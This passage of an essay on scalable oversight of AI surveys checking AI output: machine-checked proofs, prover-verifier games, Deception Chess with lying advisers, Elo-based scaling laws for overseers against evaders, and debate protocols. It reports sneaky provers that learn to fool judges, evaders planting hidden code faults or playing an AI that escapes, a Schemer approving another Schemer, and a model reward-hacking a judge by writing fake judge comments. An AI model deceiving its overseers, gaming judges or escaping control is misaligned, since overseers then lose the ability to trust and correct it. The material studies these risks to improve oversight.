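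A formal proof may also not match the written paper. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, took its AI agents about 88 hours, and that formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17. A Cambridge team under Anders Hansen then found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably correct, but someone who studies the paper to learn why it is true is reading an argument that the kernel has not checked.

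In late October OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee "would like to be convinced that [the proof] is correct", according to Hindustan Times. Until the proof is released, everyone else has to rely on the reputations of OpenAI and the committee, which is what an easily checkable proof is supposed to make unnecessary.

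### Training models to be easy to check

Most work that people want from AI will never have a Lean proof, so it would help if models at least wrote so that weaker readers could follow. They don't always do this by themselves. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among the October results and could not understand the paper.

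In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used school maths problems with known answers to train models to write solutions that a weaker model could check. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger model, the prover, earned reward for solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct. In the prover's "helpful" role, these solutions had to be correct, and in its "sneaky" role, they had to be wrong. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle.

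Over these rounds the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although nobody had trained the prover on their judgements. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to check. So some of the trouble Wen's raters had may come from how developers train models, as well as from how hard the work is.

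But the people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, because its training had also made it better at fooling them. The method therefore helps only if the developer ends up with the helpful model. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, which the researchers call a "legibility tax". Rewarding the two roles differently also required the right answers, which is a serious limitation when nobody knows them.

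*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of this by fixing the checker in advance instead of training it. The paper's model finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers and proves its answer. For 391 and 299, it could answer 23 and give the multipliers −3 and 4. The checker confirms that 23 divides both numbers and that −3 × 391 + 4 × 299 = 23. Any number that divides both 391 and 299 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 23, so no common divisor can be larger than 23. The model can't get a wrong answer past this check, however it was trained. But somebody has to devise such a check for each kind of problem.

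DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) returned to trained checkers, this time for full written proofs. One model scored the proofs and listed their faults, another checked that the faults were real, and the prover learned from the scores. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard competition for undergraduates. But the checker was about as capable as the prover, so the result is little evidence of what a much weaker checker could do.

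### "This plan serves my interests"

The child in Cotra's story could use such proofs in some cases. A candidate could prove that the accounts add up, or that the payment software never sends more than $1 million without a second signature. These are precise claims, and a simple program can check the proofs.

To state "This plan serves my interests" in Lean, somebody would have to define the child's interests, including what the child will care about at 30 and how to weigh a good school against a larger fortune. The child can't do this, and neither can most adults. The child could settle for a stand-in, such as "the plan leaves at least $1 trillion in the company's account in ten years". But a Sycophant could give a valid proof that its plan meets this condition even if the plan neglects everything else.

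Even the stand-in needs assumptions about customers, competitors and interest rates, and a proof shows only that the conclusion follows from them. If the candidate chooses the assumptions, most of the opportunity to deceive lies in that choice, and judging whether they are true is the sort of task the child wanted an adult for. In the graph test, by contrast, the checker has both graphs and needs no outside facts.

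### Is alignment unverifiable?

In the June 2026 preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita makes the stronger claim that no algorithm could certify that a truly general AI system has a given safety property, even if the property is stated precisely.

Rice's theorem of 1953 rules out a perfect checker for any non-trivial property of what programs do. Suppose we had a perfect safety checker. For any program A, we could write a program B that runs A and, if A finishes, does something unsafe. B is unsafe exactly when A finishes, so checking B would tell us whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for all programs.

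Real computers have finite memory, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes that checking every state a machine can reach would, in principle, get around the theorem for any single fixed, finite system. But he points out that checking just one system can take an impossible amount of work, and that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary property holds across all possible finite systems. He also proves that when a system can rewrite itself, for some kinds of rewriting no algorithm can tell in every case whether a property will still hold after the next change. He argues that using a second AI as supervisor doesn't help, because it would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own.

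The theorems he relies on are correct, but they only rule out a single method that gives the right verdict on every possible system. An overseer needs much less. She can reject any system she can't verify, including some that are safe, and she can insist that developers build systems that are easy to verify. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, but Lean can check proofs because somebody supplies the proof along with the statement.

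Melo and colleagues (2025) make this reply in *Machines That Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that nobody can test an arbitrary AI for alignment, and propose building systems from parts that already have proofs, with a guarantee that each run ends. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this covers only one configuration at a time, while a self-modifying system may turn into any other. His objection is fair if the system can rewrite itself freely. But suppose a thermostat rewrites its own schedule every night and passes every setting through a fixed line of code that keeps it between 15 and 25 degrees. As long as the thermostat can't alter that line, we can prove that it will never set the temperature to 30, however often its schedule changes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes avoids his theorem, but says that doing so gives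 up some capacity for self-improvement.

His other two obstacles also look smaller once the checker can demand evidence. The first is that he rates checking a single finite system as PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. That is a barrier for a checker who works alone, but Shamir's theorem shows that a weak checker can verify the answer to any PSPACE problem, with a tiny chance of error, by questioning a prover strong enough to find it. The second is his proof that a system can always evade a weaker supervisor. It applies to supervisors who look at a finite sample of behaviour, because the system can behave well on the sample and badly elsewhere, much as in Santos-Grueiro's theorem. Lean's kernel avoids this problem by checking a proof that covers every case.

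Verifying an AI model is still a long way off. The best-known success in ordinary software is seL4, the core of an operating system. Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a machine-checked proof for it in 2009. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code, written with the proof in mind, and the work took roughly 20 person-years. A large neural network has billions of weights that nobody wrote, and no one has a specification for most of what it should do. For now, it is more realistic to prove things about the software around a model, or about particular outputs such as a piece of code.

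An overseer could also require a proof that each action is safe before the system takes it, an arrangement known as proof-carrying code. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the system could then not take safe actions whose proofs are too long for the checker. That restriction could be reasonable for a program that controls a power station, but it would severely limit a chief executive, because hardly any business decision comes with a proof that it is safe.

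## Chess players advised by stronger players who may lie

A strong chess player may recommend a quiet king move for reasons that a beginner can't follow, and the beginner can check little more than whether the move is legal and whether it immediately loses a piece. But a game ends within hours and its result is clear, so chess offers a quick and easy way to study what happens when a weak player takes advice from stronger players who may want him to lose.

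Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed a version with one adviser in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*. (An oracle is an AI system that can only send and receive messages.) Chance decides before the game whether the adviser wants the player to win or to lose, and the player knows the odds but not which kind of adviser it has. Miller and colleagues wanted to train AI systems for every role and then see how likely the adviser must be to be friendly before the player uses its advice. If the player ignored any adviser with less than a 40% chance of being friendly, that would be worse news for people who hope to use untrusted AI advice than if the cutoff were 20%.

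A player should sometimes follow advice from someone who is probably an enemy. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, the player may open only one, and the adviser knows where the prize is. A guess wins one time in ten, so the player should follow the advice if there is more than a 10% chance that the adviser is friendly. A chess player in a hopeless position has just as little to lose, but in a level position bad advice can do a lot of harm.

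Miller and colleagues expected a hostile adviser to suggest moves that look good but go wrong a few moves later. This also makes a friendly adviser's job harder. The best move can look bizarre, so a friendly adviser may have to suggest moves that look strong as well as being strong. It also cannot prove its good faith in words, because a hostile adviser can say the same things.

### One honest adviser and two liars

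In October 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, suggested a similar experiment with people. He wanted to know whether humans could get AI systems to solve the alignment problem if they couldn't trust the answers. Within about three weeks, a user of the forum LessWrong had organised a game and described it in *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023).

The weaker player chooses every move, and three advisers discuss each position with him in a group chat. One adviser is honest, and the other two want him to lose. His opponent is a computer program that should usually beat him and usually lose to his advisers.

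Alex, the weaker player in the first game, would probably have been rated 800 to 900 by the US Chess Federation, and his advisers 1500 to 1600. The program was Komodo 12, which Chess.com lists at 1600, though Zane put its real strength at 1200 to 1300. They used about two and a half of their three hours. Zane drew the role of honest adviser. Neither liar knew for certain who the other was.

Both liars began with good advice to win trust. On move 17 one of them suggested a pawn move that was Alex's first big mistake, and nobody objected much. Four moves later Zane recommended an aggressive queen move. The other liar warned that it was probably a plot to get the queen trapped, and Alex played something safer. The liar was right about the move. Near the end Zane recommended a sacrifice that he thought led to a simple win, but Alex refused it because it looked suspicious.

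Alex won anyway, partly because the program played several poor moves, including one that gave away a pawn for nothing. Around move 28, the first liar began recommending a king move that everybody else thought was terrible, and he kept recommending it for a while. He later explained that he couldn't back down, since an honest adviser would not change his mind just because two liars disagreed with him. He admitted his role before the game ended, which left two candidates for the honest adviser, and Alex gave the wrong one a 70% chance of being honest.

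Max, the weaker player in the second game, was new to chess. His three advisers had Chess.com ratings of about 1900. His opponent was Komodo 10, which the site lists at 1400, though Zane thought that rating was also too high. Max had trouble with chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one his advisers had suggested. On move 22, Blake, a dishonest adviser, urged him to capture a rook with his knight. Conor, the honest adviser, insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max was worried about the clock and took the rook immediately. He lost his queen on the next move, and the program checkmated him 11 moves after that.

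Afterwards Max said he was sure that Blake was lying, though he may have become sure only after losing his queen. He had thought there was only one liar, but when Zane told him there were two, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence.

Alex won despite trusting the wrong adviser because he could judge many of the suggestions for himself, and much of what the liars told him was sound. Max could judge far fewer suggestions, and he lost even though he had spotted a liar. Capturing a rook looks like a gain to a beginner, and although Max knew that Blake was a liar, he still didn't know which move to play instead, especially since a good liar recommends many good moves.

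### One win out of two

At the usual 95% confidence level, one win in two games is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The games show that both outcomes can happen, but not how often each does or how fast the player's chances fall as his advisers become stronger.

The larger gap in skill may explain Max's defeat, and the discussion offers some support for this. The advisers could rarely explain a line to him more than one or two moves deep, so they argued about general strategy instead. The honest adviser found it harder to justify his suggestions that way, since anybody can say that a move "puts pressure on the king". This seems to me the most worrying detail in either game, because the honest adviser can demonstrate less as the gap widens.

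But too much else differed between the games. Max had a different opponent, misunderstood the number of liars, and kept worrying about time, although the game ended with most of an hour unused. Neither player played a control game against the same program, alone or with three honest advisers, so we don't know whether Max would have lost without any lies.

Readers of the second write-up disagreed about whether the confusion over notation spoiled the experiment. Some thought a beginner who misreads moves will lose no matter who advises him. One reader replied that people who oversee advanced AI will also be confused about the basics, and that preventing such errors is part of an adviser's job. I think both views are right, but the experiment would still need a control game to separate the effects of confusion from those of lies.

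Some evidence from another game suggests that honest advice can help beginners. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan et al., 2024) describes a dozen games of Diplomacy, a negotiation game, in which players received advice from Cicero, an AI system that the paper calls superhuman at the game. The advice helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes beat them. Reading the advice could help even when players didn't follow it.

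Zane never got beyond two games, probably because each takes several people an evening. A follow-up by Richard Willis, *AI debate*, let readers judge written arguments between two "AIs" about fixed chess positions. This is quicker, and the judge can't work out who is honest from how earlier advice turned out. Another suggestion, which Miller and colleagues had made earlier, was to use a single adviser with a secret goal. This would probably be harder for the player, because in experiments reviewed in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges did worse with one adviser who might be wrong than with two who argued against each other.

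### Chess teams made of language models

AI models could now play every role in Deception Chess. The closest experiment so far seems to be the one in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026). Four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro discuss four possible moves, vote, and play the winning move against a chess program with its rating set to 2200. The copies are equally strong, so the experiment doesn't test a weak player with stronger advisers. But it has the controls that the 2023 games lacked, with 20 games in each setting.

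A single copy playing alone typically finished level with the program. Four honest copies finished about two pawns ahead, and a team with one liar finished between one and three pawns behind. When the researchers replaced one member with a weak but honest player, the team's advantage shrank by only about a pawn, so lying caused most of the damage.

Warning the team that one member might be a liar helped a lot when there was one. When there wasn't, the warning made the team's play worse by about a pawn and a half, because honest copies accused each other and sometimes themselves. Another copy of the same model, acting as judge, read the full discussions and missed 61% of the liars. It tended to treat anyone who argued sensibly for a plausible move as honest, which is roughly the mistake Alex made.

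A much smaller model was more useful after training on thousands of messages, each labeled honest or lying. It caught the liar in only about a third of turns, but one detection was enough to remove the liar for the rest of the game. The team then did about as well as one with no liar. Le Mercier and colleagues tested one model on one task and don't claim the results carry over to others.

Other researchers have built games in which the adviser actually knows more than the person being advised. *The Point of No Return* (2026) includes a game in which a guide who can see a whole maze gives directions to an explorer who sees only part of it. The explorer can accept or challenge each direction. In another of its games, an adviser earns commission, and an investor can listen to the advice or audit it.

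### What a 400-point gap means

Chess already has a standard measure of how far apart two players are. If your opponent's Elo rating is *D* points above yours, your expected score is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. In games without draws, this is simply your chance of winning. It is 50% against an equal, 36% against somebody 100 points stronger, and 24% at 200 points. At 400 points, 10^(400/400) is 10, so your chance is 1/11, or about 9%. At 800 points it is 1%. Only the difference matters, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change nothing.

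If we take the middle of Zane's guesses, Alex was rated 850, 400 points below the program at 1250. Playing alone, he could expect to score about 9% against the program, while an adviser rated 1550 could expect about 85%. On those figures, Alex's win is decent evidence that having advisers helped him, even with two liars among the three. If the program was 200 points weaker, Alex could have expected 24% alone, and his win is weaker evidence that they helped.

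### Separate ratings for overseers and evaders

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied Elo ratings to oversight. They point out that regulators set numerical safety targets for aircraft and nuclear reactors, while most guarantees about overseeing AI in stages have been qualitative. In their games, an overseer (which they call the "Guard") tries to catch or stop an evader (the "Houdini").

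Each model plays both roles against the others and receives a separate rating for each role, because a model may be good at hiding a fault in a program but bad at finding one. The researchers compare these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating.

The researchers expected a model's rating in a game to rise in a straight line with its general ability, with a flat stretch at each end. Below some level of ability, a model can't play the game at all, and small improvements don't help. Above some higher level, it has nothing left to learn. They tested this on a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then moving to 6, 11, 16 and 21, so a model that has learned this strategy can't improve further. The results roughly followed the expected curve.

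Engels and colleagues then fitted ratings in four games that resemble oversight more closely. The last column gives the overseer's estimated chance of beating an evader whose general ability is rated 400 points higher.

| Game | What the overseer does | What the evader does | Overseer's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the killer among them | Kills villagers by night and avoids suspicion by day | 13.5% |
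| Debate | A judge picks an answer after three rounds of argument | Two debaters defend opposite answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Reviews a program for hidden faults | Plants a fault that ordinary tests don't reveal | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to keep a fictional AI under control | Plays that AI, gains trust and tries to escape | 9.4% |

The 51.7% score in Debate is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time. In the other games, an overseer who acts at random almost never wins, so Debate's much higher score doesn't show that oversight works best there.

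All of these figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. The models' Arena ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points, so the researchers extended the fitted lines and assumed that they never flatten. The figures also assume that the overseer uses the best number of stages, so a single step would do no better and could do worse.

The extrapolation matters most for the code game. Even the strongest evaders tested did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. The 10.0% estimate is low because the line is steep for evaders and nearly flat for overseers. But more capable evaders did better mainly because more of their hidden faults worked, and their working faults were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker models. This improvement should stop once nearly every model can plant a working fault, so 10.0% may be too pessimistic for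 this game. However, the faults were simple, and people often found them obvious. Real attacks can be spread over many files, which would make the overseer's job harder.

In Mafia, overseers and evaders both improved with ability, but overseers improved faster. In debate and the war game, greater ability helped overseers but hardly helped evaders. A developer would want a task like these two, though the low success rate in the war game shows that the overseer gaining more from ability isn't enough if the evader starts far ahead.

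Engels and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They told models to deceive instead of training them to do it. Two advanced debaters might collude against the judge. In the war game, pretending to escape is very different from escaping, and another AI model decided what happened. That model often reused characters, and a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma appeared in 12% of the transcripts. Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect measure of ability because its ratings come from users' preferences, which can reward the wrong things, as we saw with human raters.

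### Overseeing in stages

If a 400-point gap is too wide, an overseer could try to cross it in smaller steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. All the stages have to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

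Suppose a point of general ability is worth exactly one point in the game for both roles, so that both slopes are 1. Let *G* be the total gap in general ability, *n* the number of stages, and *a* the overseer's head start, meaning its rating in the game minus that of an evader with the same general ability. At each stage the evader gains *G*/*n* points from being abler and loses *a* points to the head start. The overall chance of success is therefore

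*P* = [1 / (1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *a*)/400))]^*n*.

For a general gap of 400 points this gives:

| Overseer's head start | 1 stage | 2 stages | 4 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

With no head start, an overseer facing the evader's whole 400-point advantage in a single step has a 9% chance of success. Splitting the step into two stages cuts the gap to 200 points each and raises the chance per stage to 24%, but the overseer must succeed at both, so its overall chance falls to 6%. More stages lower it further, because the overseer is always the weaker side and has less than a 50% chance at each one.

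A head start of 400 points in the game makes the first overseer equal to the final evader, so oversight in a single stage succeeds half the time. With two stages, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each and wins each 76% of the time and both 58% of the time. With four stages, it wins each 85% of the time but all four only 52% of the time. Beyond the best number of stages, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

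Cotra hopes that each generation of AI systems can help manage the risks from the next. Smaller steps between generations help only if an overseer can already catch an equally able evader more often than not. Whether it can depends on the task, and dividing the gap into smaller steps doesn't create that advantage. Engels and colleagues prove that if overseeing and evading improve at the same rate with general ability, and the overseer has no advantage over an equally able evader, a single step is always best, even when it is unlikely to succeed.

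Developers also can't stop at the best number of stages, because they keep building new models. Suppose each generation's check of the next is correct 95% of the time, and one failure means losing control for good. The chance of getting through ten checks without a failure is about 60%, and it drops below half at the fourteenth, which comes after about seven years if there is a new generation every six months. If each check is correct 99% of the time, the chance takes about 34 years to fall to half.

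These calculations may be too pessimistic, since people could notice a bad handover later and return to an older model, or use several different overseers so that one mistake isn't fatal. But they may also be too optimistic, because they treat the stages as independent. A Schemer that passes one check becomes the overseer at the next, where it could deliberately approve another Schemer. The people in charge would then see the same record of successful checks as they would if every model were trustworthy.

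For this reason, the head start seems more important than the number of stages. In the chess experiment, a judge as capable as the liars missed most of them, while a much weaker model with special training did well enough to rescue the team. The researchers could train it because they had assigned the liars and so knew which messages to label. Developers can do the same with lies they plant, but they have no such labels for a model that is already deceiving them.

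## Debates between stronger systems before a weaker judge

The advisers in Deception Chess could argue about anything, so the honest one often had to answer vague remarks about strategy with equally vague remarks. The player might have done better if the rules had forced the advisers to narrow each disagreement to one point that he could check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems under rules of this kind.

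Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks as the winner the one that gave the most true and useful information. The systems may give the same answer, but in many experiments one must defend a wrong answer, so that researchers can see whether the system defending the right one wins. Debate depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds for a given kind of question.

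### From a disputed count to a single number

One of their examples is a choice of holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first system objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. You can check that claim in a few minutes, without comparing every possible destination. The debate follows only one line of argument, but it is also evidence about the arguments the systems left out, because each had every reason to choose its best objection at each turn.

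The same thing works with numbers. Suppose debater A claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

1. A has to split its count between the two halves of the range. It says there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15.
2. Debater B says the second count is false. A splits it again, into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15.
3. B attacks the count for 12 to 15. A says there is one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15.
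4. B attacks the count for 14–15. A has to name the prime and says 15.
5. The judge divides 15 by 3, and A loses.

If A's first count had been right, A could have given a true count for every half, and B would have had no false count to attack. Each step halves the range, so 30 steps are enough to narrow a false count of the primes below a billion to a false claim about one number. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether that number is prime.

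Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE in this way. A judge working alone can answer only questions it can solve quickly. With one adviser, it can also answer questions whose solutions are quick to check. With two debaters, A and B, the question becomes whether A can win the judge's acceptance no matter how B replies at each turn. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE. Interactive proofs also cover PSPACE, but they use coin flips instead of an opponent to select what the judge checks.

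The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally, always finding their best possible statements however much calculation that takes, and that the judge never gets the last step wrong. No real system can play optimally, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy.

They also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture and named different digits, one of them falsely. They then took turns revealing a total of six pixels to the judge, a simple neural network. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest program won on 88.9% of the pictures, even though the researchers counted a picture as lost if any of the nine possible wrong digits won. These results required the lying program to name its digit at the start. When it could change its answer during the debate,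 the honest program's success rate fell to 74.4%.

Most of the successful lies claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so the honest one could not point to the dark space where an 8 would have had a line. A true answer can lose if the rules don't let its defender show the evidence.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, B always knew which half contained the false count. To know this for the primes below 10¹⁰⁰, B would have to count far more numbers than any computer could. A debater with limited computing power may know that a claim is false but be unable to say where the argument for it goes wrong.

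Suppose somebody makes a 600-digit number by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime and makes two claims: it has no factor between 2 and some large number *X*, and none between *X* and the number's square root. If both were true, the number would be prime. The honest debater knows that one of them is false, but to say which, it would have to find the factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. It can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's long proof that the quick test is reliable.

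This is the obfuscated-argument problem. Suppose a judge has time to check only 20 steps of a 1,000-step argument that contains one mistake. The judge will find the mistake 2% of the time, so the flawed argument will pass 98% of the time. A sound argument always passes, so a pass raises the odds that an argument is sound by a factor of only 1.02.

In this case the judge might notice that the liar's argument is oddly structured. But Elizabeth Barnes reported in 2020 that obfuscated arguments had also emerged in actual debates. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take this as a sign that debaters are likely to produce them in some settings.

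Their own protocol makes the debater who offers the argument responsible for showing that it holds up:

1. The prover breaks its claim down into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each of these is to be true.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimator's figure is too high or too low.
4. They break that claim down in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

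Suppose the prover has written a program in ten parts and knows that one part has a bug, but neither system knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of working. The prover can't gain by disputing any of these estimates, because whichever part it picks will work nine times in ten. It scores about zero and fails to establish that the whole program works. Under the 2018 rules, the estimator would have had to find the bug.

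Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this against any dishonest prover, on average, with not much more computing power than the prover has. To prove that an honest prover can win, they also assume that its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimator's probabilities can't change the conclusion. An argument is stable, for example, if ten independent tests support a claim and six would have been enough. Without stability, a true claim can lose if it depends on every one of many steps. Suppose a program has 1,000 parts, all of which work, and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of working. Each estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing by objecting, but the same estimates also fit a program in which one part is always broken.

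The protocol rejects a true claim if the prover can't find a stable argument for it. That is safer than accepting a false claim, but it could happen often, because a plan for a company, for example, often depends on several things all going right. Three of the co-authors also found and corrected an error in the definition of stability used in the main theorem of an earlier version.

### Stories that the judge could not read

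Starting in 2022, several groups tested debate using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Only the debaters could read the passage, so the judge had to rely on what they said about it.

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of argument from human debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found gains with language models as debaters, and larger gains when they selected for persuasiveness. The 2023 and 2024 studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Khan's judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made them less accurate.

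These gains may reveal little about judging difficult reasoning. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, so some of it probably came from debaters finding the right sentence for the judge. An overseer of a very capable system may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested something closer to this situation in 2024 by having weaker models judge stronger ones on maths, coding, logic and questions about images. When the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

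### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model, the proposer, wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle and argued for its answer. Another copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison, the judge heard only the proposer. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers.

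| Debaters and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

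With simpler instructions, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points. The two small changes could easily be due to chance.

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. These two factors may explain the results, though five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and a developer could measure both before relying on a critic. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the results, because it is wider in the second row than in the first, but only the first shows a gain.

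Where the critic helped, it mainly reduced how often the judge accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. That is the more useful correction in training, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them. Letting the two sides reply to each other had no measurable benefit beyond that of the critic's first statement.

People may need debate more than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers recorded the judges' beliefs beforehand and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

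Debate raised the share of human judges who chose the true claim from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, the share did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%). The effect of debate is encouraging, but random guessing between two claims would be right 50% of the time, and more than four in ten judges were still wrong after hearing both sides. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related claims that the debaters had not discussed, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

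The results for AI judges were mixed. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be due to chance. These judges started out knowing much more than the people did, so they had fewer wrong answers for debate to correct and more right answers that it could change to wrong ones.

Irving and colleagues had suggested that several judges might do better than one. In Carro's study, a weighted vote raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. Discussion was less reliable. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer changed its answer more often than a minority with the wrong one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In more varied panels, a minority with the wrong answer changed its answer more often.

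### Training on debates

All these experiments used existing models without further training. The original proposal was to train models on debates, which is harder because they then have many chances to learn what misleads the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Their model worked on maths problems and earned rewards whenever a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answer correct. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

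Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge by writing comments in its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. Each role's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes. Adding the critic raised the best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to a model trained on the true answers, which reached 77.3%. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. That matters more, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

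But debate worked only after the researchers limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrain the players. In a similar experiment the same year, Wells and colleagues found that their solver became more accurate but their critic learned to win with spurious objections.

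The instructions to the critic made little difference. Even when told to confirm correct solutions and object only to real faults, the critic got more reward for objecting, and it learned to find fault with the wording of the questions. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for persuading the judge of the true verdict. The critic learned this slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained separately. Refuting a lie is evidently not always easy, even for a system that can recognise it.

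When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason before answering, the critic began to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found that replies did not help, but their judges did not face a critic trained to win.

### Judges who know what the model thinks

In most debate experiments, the judge has no reason to expect one side to be right. Real overseers usually know which answer the model prefers, and may reasonably think it knows more than they do. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people in this position. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs.

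In their first study, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. The participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of them read its arguments for both answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall.

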